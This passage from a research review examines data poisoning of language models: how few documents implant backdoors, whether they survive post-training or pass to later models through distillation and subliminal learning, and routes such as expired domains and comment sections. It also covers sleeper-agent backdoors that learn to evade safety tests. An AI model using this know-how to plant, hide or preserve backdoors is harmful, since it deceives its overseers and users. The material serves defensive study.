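| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | One kind of response to one trigger | Rise in perplexity | Grew too, except for a fourfold range at two sizes | Number of documents needed stayed nearly constant |
| Wei and colleagues | Separate passages and personal details | Probability, choice of answers, exact continuation | Fixed | Weaker memory for the same number of copies |
| Gu and colleagues | Hundreds of thousands of biographies | Exact answers | Fixed | Almost nothing learned below a critical ratio |
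| Zhang and colleagues, beliefs | 100 comparisons, half of them with false answers | Which of two answers was more probable | Amount of clean data never varied | Not tested |

Comparing the numbers resolves part of the disagreement. In Hubble, 256 copies of a passage were enough for almost perfect detection at both model sizes, even in 500 billion tokens. That is close to the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor. Dilution was easiest to see with fewer copies, and Souly and colleagues' backdoors also failed in that range. However, a slight rise in a passage's probability is much easier to produce than visibly garbled output, so the similar numbers may be a coincidence.

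In Souly and colleagues' main runs, the largest model was 22 times the size of the smallest and trained on a corpus 22 times larger, yet it began to produce gibberish after slightly fewer poisoned documents. Model size could explain part of this. In Hubble, a model about seven times larger needed a quarter as many copies. If this trend continued over a 22-fold range of sizes, the largest model would need about a ninth as many documents as the smallest in the same corpus. But if the number needed also rose in proportion to the corpus, the largest model would still need two to three times as many documents as the smallest.

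Larger models' greater learning ability therefore can't fully reconcile premise 1 with the results for this backdoor, at least if that ability grows as it did in Hubble. It could still hide a weaker form of dilution, in which 22 times as much text requires about nine times as many poisoned documents.

What the model has to learn probably matters as well. Each copy of a Hubble passage reinforces only that passage, and Gu and colleagues' models had to learn more than a million unrelated details. By contrast, all the documents for a backdoor reinforce one association. Wei and colleagues suggest that ways of reducing memorisation might also protect against poisoning, because memorisation and poisoning both depend on how a model absorbs particular examples. Late insertion strengthened memorisation in their experiments, and they note that order matters for poisoning too. Their advice to enlarge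 the corpus is less likely to help against poisoning.

A modest extension of Hubble could decide between these explanations. Researchers would train models of the same size on corpora of, say, 20, 100 and 500 tokens per parameter, with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. Each corpus would contain a backdoor and a set of ordinary passages matched to it in length, number of copies and position in training. The researchers would score the backdoor and the passages by the probability the model assigns to the planted text and by what the model writes.

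If the effect of the passages faded as the corpus grew but the backdoor did not, the difference would come from what the model learns. If both faded, the near-constant number of poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' runs would be due in large part to the growing size of their models.

Testing why a false belief weakens requires a further comparison. With the number of false documents fixed, one set of runs would add documents that state the truth, and another would add the same amount of unrelated text. If the belief weakened only in the first set, the cause would be contradiction, as the counting learner predicts. If it weakened equally in both, the cause would be forgetting or lack of capacity, and accurate information would protect the model no better than any other text.

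## Whether implanted behaviours survive later training

Developers usually train a model further between pretraining and release, and this later training can weaken or remove a behaviour that poisoned documents have implanted. A backdoor counts against premise 3 of the dilution argument only if it survives this training.

Researchers have tested whether backdoors survive three kinds of later training. The first is clean pretraining, which continues on ordinary, unpoisoned text. The second is ordinary post-training, which turns the model into an assistant or agent using data chosen without regard to backdoors. The third is targeted training on examples that oppose the planted behaviour, such as English answers for a model that has learned to switch to German. Backdoors have survived some of these but not others, so describing a backdoor as "persistent" is of little use without specifying the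 training it survived.

### What a step of later training does to a backdoor

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse the effect of later training with a first-order approximation, which is accurate when gradient steps are short. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the average negative log-probability of the planted response on triggered prompts, so that a lower value means a stronger backdoor. Let $L_{\text{clean}}$ be the loss on clean data. After one step on clean data with learning rate $\eta$, the backdoor's loss is approximately

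$$L_{\text{bd}} - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{bd}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{clean}}$$

If a clean training step moves the parameters in a direction that opposes the backdoor, the product of the two gradients is negative, the backdoor's loss rises, and the backdoor weakens. If the product is zero, the step does not affect the backdoor.

The two-parameter model used earlier shows how much this product can vary. Let $p$ be the probability of the planted response with the trigger and $p_0$ its probability without the trigger. A clean example without the trigger raises the backdoor's loss by $\eta(1-p)p_0$. An example that pairs the trigger with a normal response raises it by $2\eta p(1-p)$. If $p$ is 80% and $p_0$ is one in a million, the example with the trigger raises the loss by more than a million times as much.

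Developers who don't know the trigger cannot write training examples that contain it. But clean examples weaken the backdoor more when $p_0$, the rate at which the model gives the planted response without the trigger, is large, because the model then has more to unlearn. This helps explain why post-training removes some backdoors and barely affects others.

### Clean pretraining

Souly and colleagues planted a language-switching backdoor in three Pythia models. The backdoor faded slowly after poisoned text was removed from training, at different speeds in the three models. The models' earlier training had differed in how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of that batch was poisoned.

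The shortest clean run lasted about 1,700 steps, or 3.6 billion tokens. Pythia's original schedule had 72,000 steps left, so the test covered only the beginning of the training that would normally follow such a backdoor. Hubble's models lost passages that had appeared 256 times in their training data, but this happened over the course of 75 billion tokens of clean text, about twenty times as many as in the shortest run.

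This test matters less when the poison is scattered through the whole corpus. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random in a training run, the last one appears on average when the run is 99.6% complete, so very little clean pretraining follows it.

Whether an implanted behaviour survives later training matters more if the poisoned source drops out of the data early, or if developers finish training on selected text that contains no poison. Olmo 3's two shorter stages after the main pretraining run totalled between 150 and 200 billion tokens, at least forty times the length of the shortest Pythia test. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows whether poison persists differently when developers add a stage of high-quality data.

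### Ordinary post-training

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, then post-trained the models on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning used helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful requests. Direct preference optimisation then used preferences from the same two datasets. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with unpoisoned models.

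The gibberish backdoor survived almost intact. After both stages, the trigger made poisoned models produce gibberish on up to 100% of prompts.

A clean model may also reveal its prompt if someone asks cleverly, so the researchers compared the prompt-leaking backdoor with a hand-written extraction attack on clean models. They measured how much of the prompt reappeared in the answer. The backdoor leaked slightly less than the hand-written attack in the smallest model, but more in models above 1 billion parameters. This was the only attack to which larger models were clearly more vulnerable.

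The third backdoor, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more consistently than clean models did. The trigger did often make the output incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, after limited pretraining, may have been unable to answer such a prompt coherently.

The gradient calculation suggests another explanation. A model fresh from pretraining often continues harmful text even without a trigger, so $p_0$ is large and safety training produces large gradients against compliance. Ordinary post-training therefore partly targeted the behaviour that the harmful-compliance backdoor implants. The same model almost never writes gibberish unprompted, so ordinary conversations contain little gibberish for training to correct.

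Zhang and colleagues then lowered the amount of poison for the gibberish backdoor. The results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%, and even at 0.001%, or a million tokens, the effect was still clear after post-training. The poisoned documents were at most about 300 tokens long, so a million tokens meant more than 3,000 documents. Because every model had the same amount of training text, the study cannot show whether persistence depends on the poison count or the poisoning rate.

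Ordinary fine-tuning can also remove a backdoor almost completely. In one set of runs, Souly and colleagues trained Llama on all the poisoned examples first, then on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless instructions, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples had come first.

The same number of harmless instructions made little difference when the poisoned examples were mixed in at random. If 100 poisoned examples are spread among 100,000 clean ones, the model trains on one about every thousand examples throughout training, and each one offsets some of the forgetting. Clean data can therefore erase a backdoor when it comes after the poisoned examples, even if it fails to prevent one when mixed in with them.

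Zhan and colleagues examined SFT and RL separately. They fine-tuned a backdoor into three open coding models that made them send out a file of login credentials. They then trained each model with 3,000 steps of SFT on successful software tasks and 150 steps of RL that rewarded it for fixing software problems. The table shows the attack success rate when the trigger appeared at a random point in the task.

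| Parameters | Before clean training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and RL left the remainder almost unchanged. Each figure comes from 100 prompts with one attempt per prompt. When the trigger came at the first possible point instead, the largest model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL, while the other two models' rates did not change. The researchers could not explain the rise or say whether it would recur. They also cite *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert et al., 2025), in which RL made agents better at ordinary tasks but left the success of their backdoors essentially unchanged.

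One likely reason is that RL corrects only what a model does during training. If the training tasks never contain the trigger, the model doesn't issue the planted command, so the reward never penalises it. But the SFT examples also lacked the trigger, so the difference may come partly from the much greater number of SFT steps.

This backdoor did not persist more in larger models. After SFT, its rate in the 30-billion-parameter model was about a third of that in the 7-billion-parameter model, though the comparison is rough because the 30-billion-parameter model comes from a different family from the other two.

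Evidence on DPO is also mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts after poisoned SFT. Clean DPO deactivated it in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A reward model, which predicts human preferences, then gave similar scores to answers with and without the trigger. DPO trains directly on preferences, so it may have counteracted whatever had made the triggered answers score differently.

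### An agent backdoor after three stages of post-training

Hu and colleagues measured the success rate of their agent backdoor after each stage of post-training, in models with the Qwen3 architecture. The table gives averages from three runs at each model size, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. The poisoned documents were of the more effective style, which stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose instead of showing it in sample conversations.

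| Trigger and parameters | Pass@32 after SFT | Pass@32 after DPO | Pass@32 after RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
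| Rare string, 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The study's results given earlier are Pass@32 scores, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues put this measure first because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and an attacker needs only one success. Pass@1, the share of all individual attempts that succeeded, is a better measure of the model's typical behaviour and is fairer to compare with Zhan and colleagues' results.

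If every attempt on every prompt had the same probability $q$ of success, the two measures would be related by

$$\text{Pass@32} = 1-(1-q)^{32}$$

For the largest model with the rare string, $q = 1.8\%$ would give a Pass@32 of about 44%. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a small share of the prompts. Successes were also concentrated for the middle model with the file path. Its Pass@1 of 10.9% would imply success on nearly every prompt within 32 attempts, but it succeeded on about half.

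The backdoor was specific to its trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the rare-string tasks without the trigger. Clean models never issued it, with or without the trigger.

The table can't show how much SFT weakened the backdoor, because SFT also taught the models the format of the requests. For the largest model with the file path, the average Pass@32 rose from 30% to 92% during SFT. The association between trigger and command could have partly faded without this showing up in the figures.

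DPO was a mild test in this experiment. It trained on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety for roughly 220 steps, with a peak learning rate one-fortieth of SFT's. None of the pairs directly opposed the planted command. RL used 200 command-line tasks and slightly lowered the average Pass@32 in five of the six rows.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Their results fit this, but the larger models may have had a stronger backdoor when post-training began. Without a usable measurement at that point, the experiment cannot show whether larger models learned the backdoor better or retained it better.

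The study's 92.7% and 1.4% results differ in both trigger and poisoning rate. The 92.7% came from using the file-path trigger and poisoning 0.1% of the corpus. The 1.4% came from a single run of the largest model with the rare-string trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus. The right comparison for the 1.4% is the 20.0% from the run with the same trigger at a 0.1% poisoning rate.

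That test had 1,000 prompts, so 1.4% is 14 prompts. The Pass@1 was 0.07%, or about 22 commands in 32,000 attempts. The model had issued the command on 6 prompts after SFT and 3 after DPO, so the final 14 may partly reflect chance. The small effect is probably real, because the model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. It shows that a trace of the behaviour can survive later training at a very low poisoning rate, in a model that almost always behaves normally.

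### Training against the planted behaviour

Souly and colleagues also tried to remove the language-switching backdoor with what they called simulated alignment. Real safety training teaches a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. In their version, German answers stood in for harmful ones, so they trained the models to answer German questions in English. The examples did not have to contain the trigger.

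Two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo had learned the backdoor, one from 90 poisoned examples and the other from 180, each in a dataset of 10,000. Training on 50 to 100 alignment examples greatly reduced the attack success rate in both. With at least 100, the rate fell below 30%, but not to zero. Weakening the backdoor therefore took about as many examples as implanting it had.

Training on 2,000 alignment examples reduced the attack success rate almost to zero in Pythia, which had acquired the backdoor during resumed pretraining. This happened whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions on 52,000 ordinary examples.

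The two-parameter model offers one reason this works without the trigger. A model normally answers German questions in German, so the alignment examples correct a strong habit. Suppose the general tendency to write German, $b$, falls by 3, while the extra push from the trigger, $w$, stays the same. An 80% success rate would then drop to about 17%. In a real model, the size of the drop would depend on how much answering in German and switching to German rely on the same parameters.

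This test favoured the defender because the alignment examples opposed the exact behaviour the poison had taught. Developers can also counter harmful compliance this way, since they already train models to refuse, but they are less likely to have examples that oppose a behaviour nobody has thought of. Souly and colleagues add that OpenAI's service probably adjusts only a small number of weights, which may have made the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor easier to remove.

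In the best-known earlier study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors, one of which made them insert security flaws into code. These backdoors, by contrast, survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which tries to provoke the unwanted behaviour and train it away. They persisted more reliably in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

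Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to find. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the behaviour. Similarly, Pythia soon stopped responding to strings that only resembled its trigger.

*Sleeper Agents* tested how hard it is to remove a backdoor that a model has learned well, not whether planted web pages could create one. Zhang and colleagues point out that its backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. When they poisoned the pretraining data instead, safety training overwrote their harmful-compliance backdoor.

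Later work has also narrowed the claim about removal. Souly and colleagues note that SFT was the most effective of the methods used against backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, especially in smaller models. Consistent with this, the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' agents weakened sharply during SFT. Their RL results resemble Hubinger and colleagues' finding that the code backdoor stayed active through RL.

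Later training may remove an implanted behaviour but leave the model able to recognise its trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning could erase the link between a trigger and an action, weaken it or leave it in place. In some cases the model still recognised the trigger but took a different action. Testing only for the original action would miss such a backdoor. This fits the evidence from Gaperon that recognising a trigger and producing the response are partly separate.

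### Few documents and lasting behaviour

Researchers have mostly used separate experiments to show that a few documents are enough to implant a behaviour and that an implanted behaviour survives later training. News coverage can easily merge the two findings. The headline of heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* says a fixed number of poisoned documents "suffices for an attack". That is accurate for the models Souly and colleagues tested, but those models had not gone through the post-training that produces a chatbot.

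Research papers have also merged the two studies' findings. Hu and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, credit both Souly et al. and Zhang et al. with showing that behaviours implanted by poisoned pretraining data survive SFT and DPO. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) also appears to cite Souly et al.'s near-constant-count study for backdoors that persist after alignment.

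Zhang and colleagues showed that some implanted behaviours persist through post-training, but Souly and colleagues write that "we do not demonstrate attacks that persist through realistic post-training". They did not post-train the models from their main pretraining runs. The closest they came to post-training a model with a pretraining backdoor was a simulated alignment of Pythia, which nearly eliminated the behaviour.

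| Experiment | Clean data varied? | Later training | Backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Yes, in full pretraining runs | None | Not tested |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Yes, in resumed pretraining | Clean pretraining | Slow decline |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | No | Simulated alignment | Almost gone |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | SFT and DPO | Gibberish and prompt leaking remained, harmful compliance did not |
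| Hu and colleagues, 0.1% poison | No | SFT, DPO and RL | Remained, most strongly in the largest model |
| Hu and colleagues, 250 documents | Yes, in single runs | SFT, DPO and RL | Not seen at any size |

Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor implanted with a million poisoned tokens had a clear effect after post-training, but they did not report a clear effect with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is between those amounts. The two studies used different documents and training, so comparing them cannot establish whether 250 documents would be enough for a gibberish backdoor to survive post-training, but it does make this plausible.

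A direct test would be to give Souly and colleagues' finished models the same clean post-training and measure the gibberish response before and after. This would take far less compute than the original pretraining. The gibberish response can be measured at both points, unlike the agent's command. If the backdoor faded faster in models of the same size that had trained on more clean text, that would mean a larger corpus makes implanted behaviours more fragile, even when it does not stop models from learning them.

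## Whether an implanted behaviour passes to later models

Even a backdoor that survives post-training disappears when the developer replaces the model, unless the new model acquires it too. Whether that counts as inheritance depends on where the new model got the backdoor.

### Parents and offspring

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that anything can evolve by natural selection if it meets three conditions. Individuals must differ (variation). Offspring must resemble their parents in those differences (heredity). The differences must also affect how many offspring each individual leaves (differences in reproduction).

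Poisoning easily produces variation, since two otherwise similar models can respond differently to a trigger. Heredity is harder to establish, because either models or documents could be the parents. If models are the parents, something in an earlier model has to cause the behaviour in a later one. If the parents are instead documents, their offspring are the copies in later corpora, and a model's behaviour only indicates which documents it learned from.

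Suppose a developer's old and new models have the same backdoor because both learned it from the same web pages. If the new model would have acquired the backdoor even if the old one had never existed, then the old model did not pass it on.

### The same documents in the next corpus

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for planted material to enter published datasets. Its results suggest that how long the material lasts can vary widely.

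Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have expired, so anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, which is about 40,000 images in the smaller one. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. A buyer who keeps the domain can supply poisoned images to every developer who later downloads the dataset to train a model.

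Planted text on Wikipedia is likely to persist for less time. Editors undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, but copies of the site are made on a predictable schedule. An edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy permanently, but the next copy will normally contain the corrected article. The planted text therefore reaches later models only if developers reuse the old copy. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either kind. After they reported the problem, six of the ten datasets they studied adopted checks against altered downloads.

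Text on ordinary websites has to get through the developer's own processing. The estimate that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of entering a corpus comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first is the share of about 180,000 pages from the web archive Common Crawl that were found to have a comment section. The second is the chance that text-extraction software keeps the comment. The third is the chance that the page passes the filters used for Olmo 3.

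The first number is probably too high, because only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. For someone limited to those pages, the chance would be about 0.03%, and they would need around 820,000 pages instead of 190,000 to get 250 documents into a corpus. Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test sites, so their estimate also doesn't account for moderators deleting comments.

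### Filtering compared with dilution

Filtering removes planted documents, while dilution only adds other text around them. If someone plants text on $N$ pages and each page has a probability $s$ of passing the filter, the expected number of poisoned documents is $sN$, regardless of how much clean text the corpus contains. Filtering can therefore suppress a behaviour that would survive dilution.

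In the HALFLIFE figures, 5.5% of pages with a planted comment passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters therefore cut the number of planted documents by a factor of 18, but reduced them by only about a quarter relative to similar pages. This gives a lot of protection if the number of planted documents determines their influence, but little if their share of the corpus does.

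Removing duplicate documents had no effect on the comments' survival, presumably because each comment was on a different page. Identical copies of a whole page would be reduced to one. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. The page around a comment may matter more than its wording. If so, filters would not create the consistent differences in reproduction that selection requires.

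Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. The rewriting removes some kinds of content far more than others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase between 257 and 310 documents of each kind.

| Planted content | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| A harmful answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
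| The trigger that went with the harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of the prompt after a trigger | 1.0% |

At these rates, gibberish would survive rewriting in only 3 of 250 documents, while a planted claim would survive in about 163 of 250. The claims were written in ordinary prose, and the rewriting model preserved their meaning. Rewriting may therefore remove most backdoors with odd-looking triggers but leave false beliefs largely intact.

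A belief can also return in a later model after post-training has largely removed it from an earlier one. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on data that included comments favouring one of two rival companies or products. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured name by 19 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the increase to under 3 points, but a new model pretrained on the same comments would still learn the preference.

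### Published outputs as training data

People publish large amounts of text written by language models, and later web crawls collect some of it. A backdoor can spread this way only if someone gives the model the trigger and then publishes it together with the planted response. If developers reuse $N$ outputs, a fraction $f$ of them involve the trigger, the backdoor works with probability $q$ and a fraction $s$ pass the filters, the next corpus contains on average

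$$k' = N f q s$$

new poisoned documents. Suppose developers reuse a billion outputs and the trigger occurs in one out of 100 million. Even if the backdoor always works and every output passes the filters, the next corpus gets only 10 copies. Souly and colleagues' models failed to learn reliably from 100. If the next model also fails, it will add no copies of its own, and this route ends after one generation.

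The trigger would have to occur in one in every 4 million outputs to produce 250 copies. That is very unlikely for a secret string, so the secrecy that hides a backdoor from testers also stops it from spreading. A trigger that occurs in ordinary work, such as the file path in Hu and colleagues' experiment, would come up more often, at least among people who use such paths.

A trait with no trigger can spread more easily. If a model prefers one brand to another and the subject comes up in one of every 100,000 outputs, the preference would appear 10,000 times in a billion outputs. Any of these outputs that reached a later model's training data would be mixed with everything else on the web about the two brands, which could weaken their effect.

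Rare content can disappear from model-written text by chance alone, and as with Jenkin's animals, the risk depends only on the number of copies. If the next corpus should contain $m$ copies on average, and each appears independently, the probability that it contains none is $e^{-m}$. This is 37% when $m$ is 1 and about 0.005% when $m$ is 10. The risk accumulates over generations. If there are 10 copies at first and each leaves one copy on average in the next corpus, there is about an 18% chance that none remain after ten generations. If there are 1,000 at first, the chance is negligible.

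Real models can lose rare content faster than this, because developers often generate text with settings that favour the most probable tokens. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lost the rare parts of the original data, an effect known as model collapse. But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that adding each generation's output to the original data, instead of replacing it, avoided the collapse. Rare content is therefore more likely to survive when later corpora still include the documents that first contained it.

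### Training on a poisoned model's answers

A developer who starts from a poisoned model's weights also gets its backdoor, which remains unless later training removes it. Many developers instead use distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to imitate an existing one, the teacher. The student may train on text the teacher has written, or it may learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which also show what else the teacher was likely to write.

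In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdoors pass through the second kind of distillation. Their teachers were six backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2, each more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. They trained the students on a standard set of instructions in which the triggers were rare or absent. With the trigger, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of harmful requests, but no student complied with more than 6%. The trigger raised no student's rate by more than 3 percentage points.

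Backdoors designed to survive distillation transferred much better. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from several common words that rarely occur together. Each word slightly raises the probability of the planted response, so the student can learn the association without seeing the full trigger. Success rates in students reached about 60%, and transfer was sometimes strong even when the words came from a dataset other than the one used for distillation. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) had earlier claimed over 80% transfer for their own backdoor in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, but De Muri and colleagues say that this work assumed the attacker knew the distillation data.

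Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, 2026) compared a backdoor with more general knowledge. They trained some teacher models to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and others on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test. Student models then learned from a teacher's text or its probabilities, using ordinary instructions or sequences of numbers. The table gives averages for four students. The refusal figures are for the most effective of four triggers, which was made of common words.

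| What the student learned from | Refusals with the trigger | Score on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before distillation) | 0.8% | 26.3% |
| Text of number sequences | 1.1% | 29.4% |
| Text of answers to ordinary instructions | 1.1% | 31.1% |
| Probabilities on number sequences | 5.0% | 28.2% |
| Probabilities on ordinary instructions | 57.5% | 31.1% |

Students trained on the teachers' text acquired almost none of the backdoor, although the teachers refused at least 99% of triggered requests. Suppose a word from the trigger raises the chance of a refusal to 1%. Only about one in a hundred answers to requests containing that word will be a refusal, whereas a student trained on the teacher's probabilities learns from the increase every time the word appears.

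The evidence that test knowledge passed through number sequences is less clear. Only one student had a control. Its score rose by 3.5 points with a teacher that had trained on GPQA and by 2.0 points with one that never had, a difference of three questions out of 198. On a second, larger test the difference was 8.9 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

### The student's own data

When the distillation data contain the trigger, a student model can learn the backdoor from the data alone rather than inherit it from the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, distinguished between the two by training some students without a teacher.

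Each student trained on 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained a short, rare string that triggered a fixed refusal from the teacher. The string appeared either at the end of every triggered prompt or at random positions. Students without a teacher trained on the same prompts, paired with human answers for the ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. Sumit and colleagues measured selectivity, which is the refusal rate with the real trigger minus the average refusal rate with six similar strings. A value of 1 means a perfectly specific backdoor, and 0 means no specific response to the trigger.

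| Model family and trigger position | Teacher | Student with teacher | Student without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, at the end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

When the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. The three Llama teachers in that group had selectivities between 0.09 and 0.61, but their students all ended up near 0.91. If the students had inherited the backdoor, their selectivities should have varied as their teachers' did. The Gemma teachers often also responded to the trigger in the middle of a prompt, but their students rarely did, because the trigger had always come at the end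 in the students' own data.

The smallest student, from the Qwen family, did need a teacher to learn much of the backdoor, even though the triggered examples were the same with or without one. The difference must have come from the 2,850 ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers were easier to imitate than human ones, which left the student more capacity to learn the poisoned examples. The teacher may have helped the student learn the backdoor without passing it on.

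When the distillation data contained no triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. Keeping the trigger out of the data was enough to stop this simple backdoor, but it might not stop one built from common words.

### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a teacher model that preferred owls to generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misaligned behaviour could also spread through harmless-looking data. In their experiments, the effect appeared only when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and so started with the same parameters.

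A simplified version of the theory shows why a common starting point might matter. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\delta$, and the student still has the original ones. Let $J$ describe how a small change in the parameters changes the model's outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

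$$\eta\,\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step can therefore move the student's parameters closer to the teacher's, and a small step never moves them further away, whatever the inputs are about. This argument applies only if the two models started with the same parameters.

The same calculation explains why a backdoor usually fails to pass from teacher to student. Let $\delta_b$ be the part of the teacher's change that affects outputs only when the trigger is present. On inputs without the trigger, $J\delta_b$ is zero, so the student's step has no overlap with $\delta_b$. Mansurov and colleagues give a similar explanation in words, that a broad trait changes the teacher's probabilities in many places, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present. In a real network the separation is only approximate, and backdoors with triggers made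 of common words can pass on because the individual words have some effect.

Later work has relaxed the condition about shared parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia models that differed in initial parameters, the order of pretraining data or both. They trained students, under many settings, on number sequences written by teachers with a favourite animal. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median increase in those cases.

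| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer is possible without shared initial parameters, but it is much weaker. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, models with a common origin had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover many subjects.

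The effect seems real, though its cause is disputed. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original animal result in a 7-billion-parameter model. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters. But Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all of a model's parameters.

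How strongly a teacher shows a trait only roughly predicts how much of it the teacher will pass on. Tang and colleagues taught some teachers to favour bears by training them on specially written documents. When they moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers were about as biased, but their students acquired much less of the preference. This weakens premise 4, that a trait which has no effect on one model cannot pass to the next, because a weakly expressed trait is not necessarily weakly transmitted. It does not refute the premise, since these teachers all showed the preference. The traits were also very simple, a limitation that Cloud and colleagues acknowledge, according to Nature Asia.

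### Rare variants that nobody planted

A poisoner chooses how many documents to plant, and that number need not change as the web grows. A natural variant, such as an unusual opinion or way of speaking, may instead keep the same share of the web, because the number of people who express it grows in proportion to everyone else. The table shows what happens to a variant found in one in 100 million documents, and how rare a variant could be and still appear in 250.

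| Documents in the corpus | Copies of a variant found in one out of 100 million | Rarest variant with 250 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | One in 4 million |
| 10 billion | 100 | One in 40 million |
| 100 billion | 1,000 | One in 400 million |

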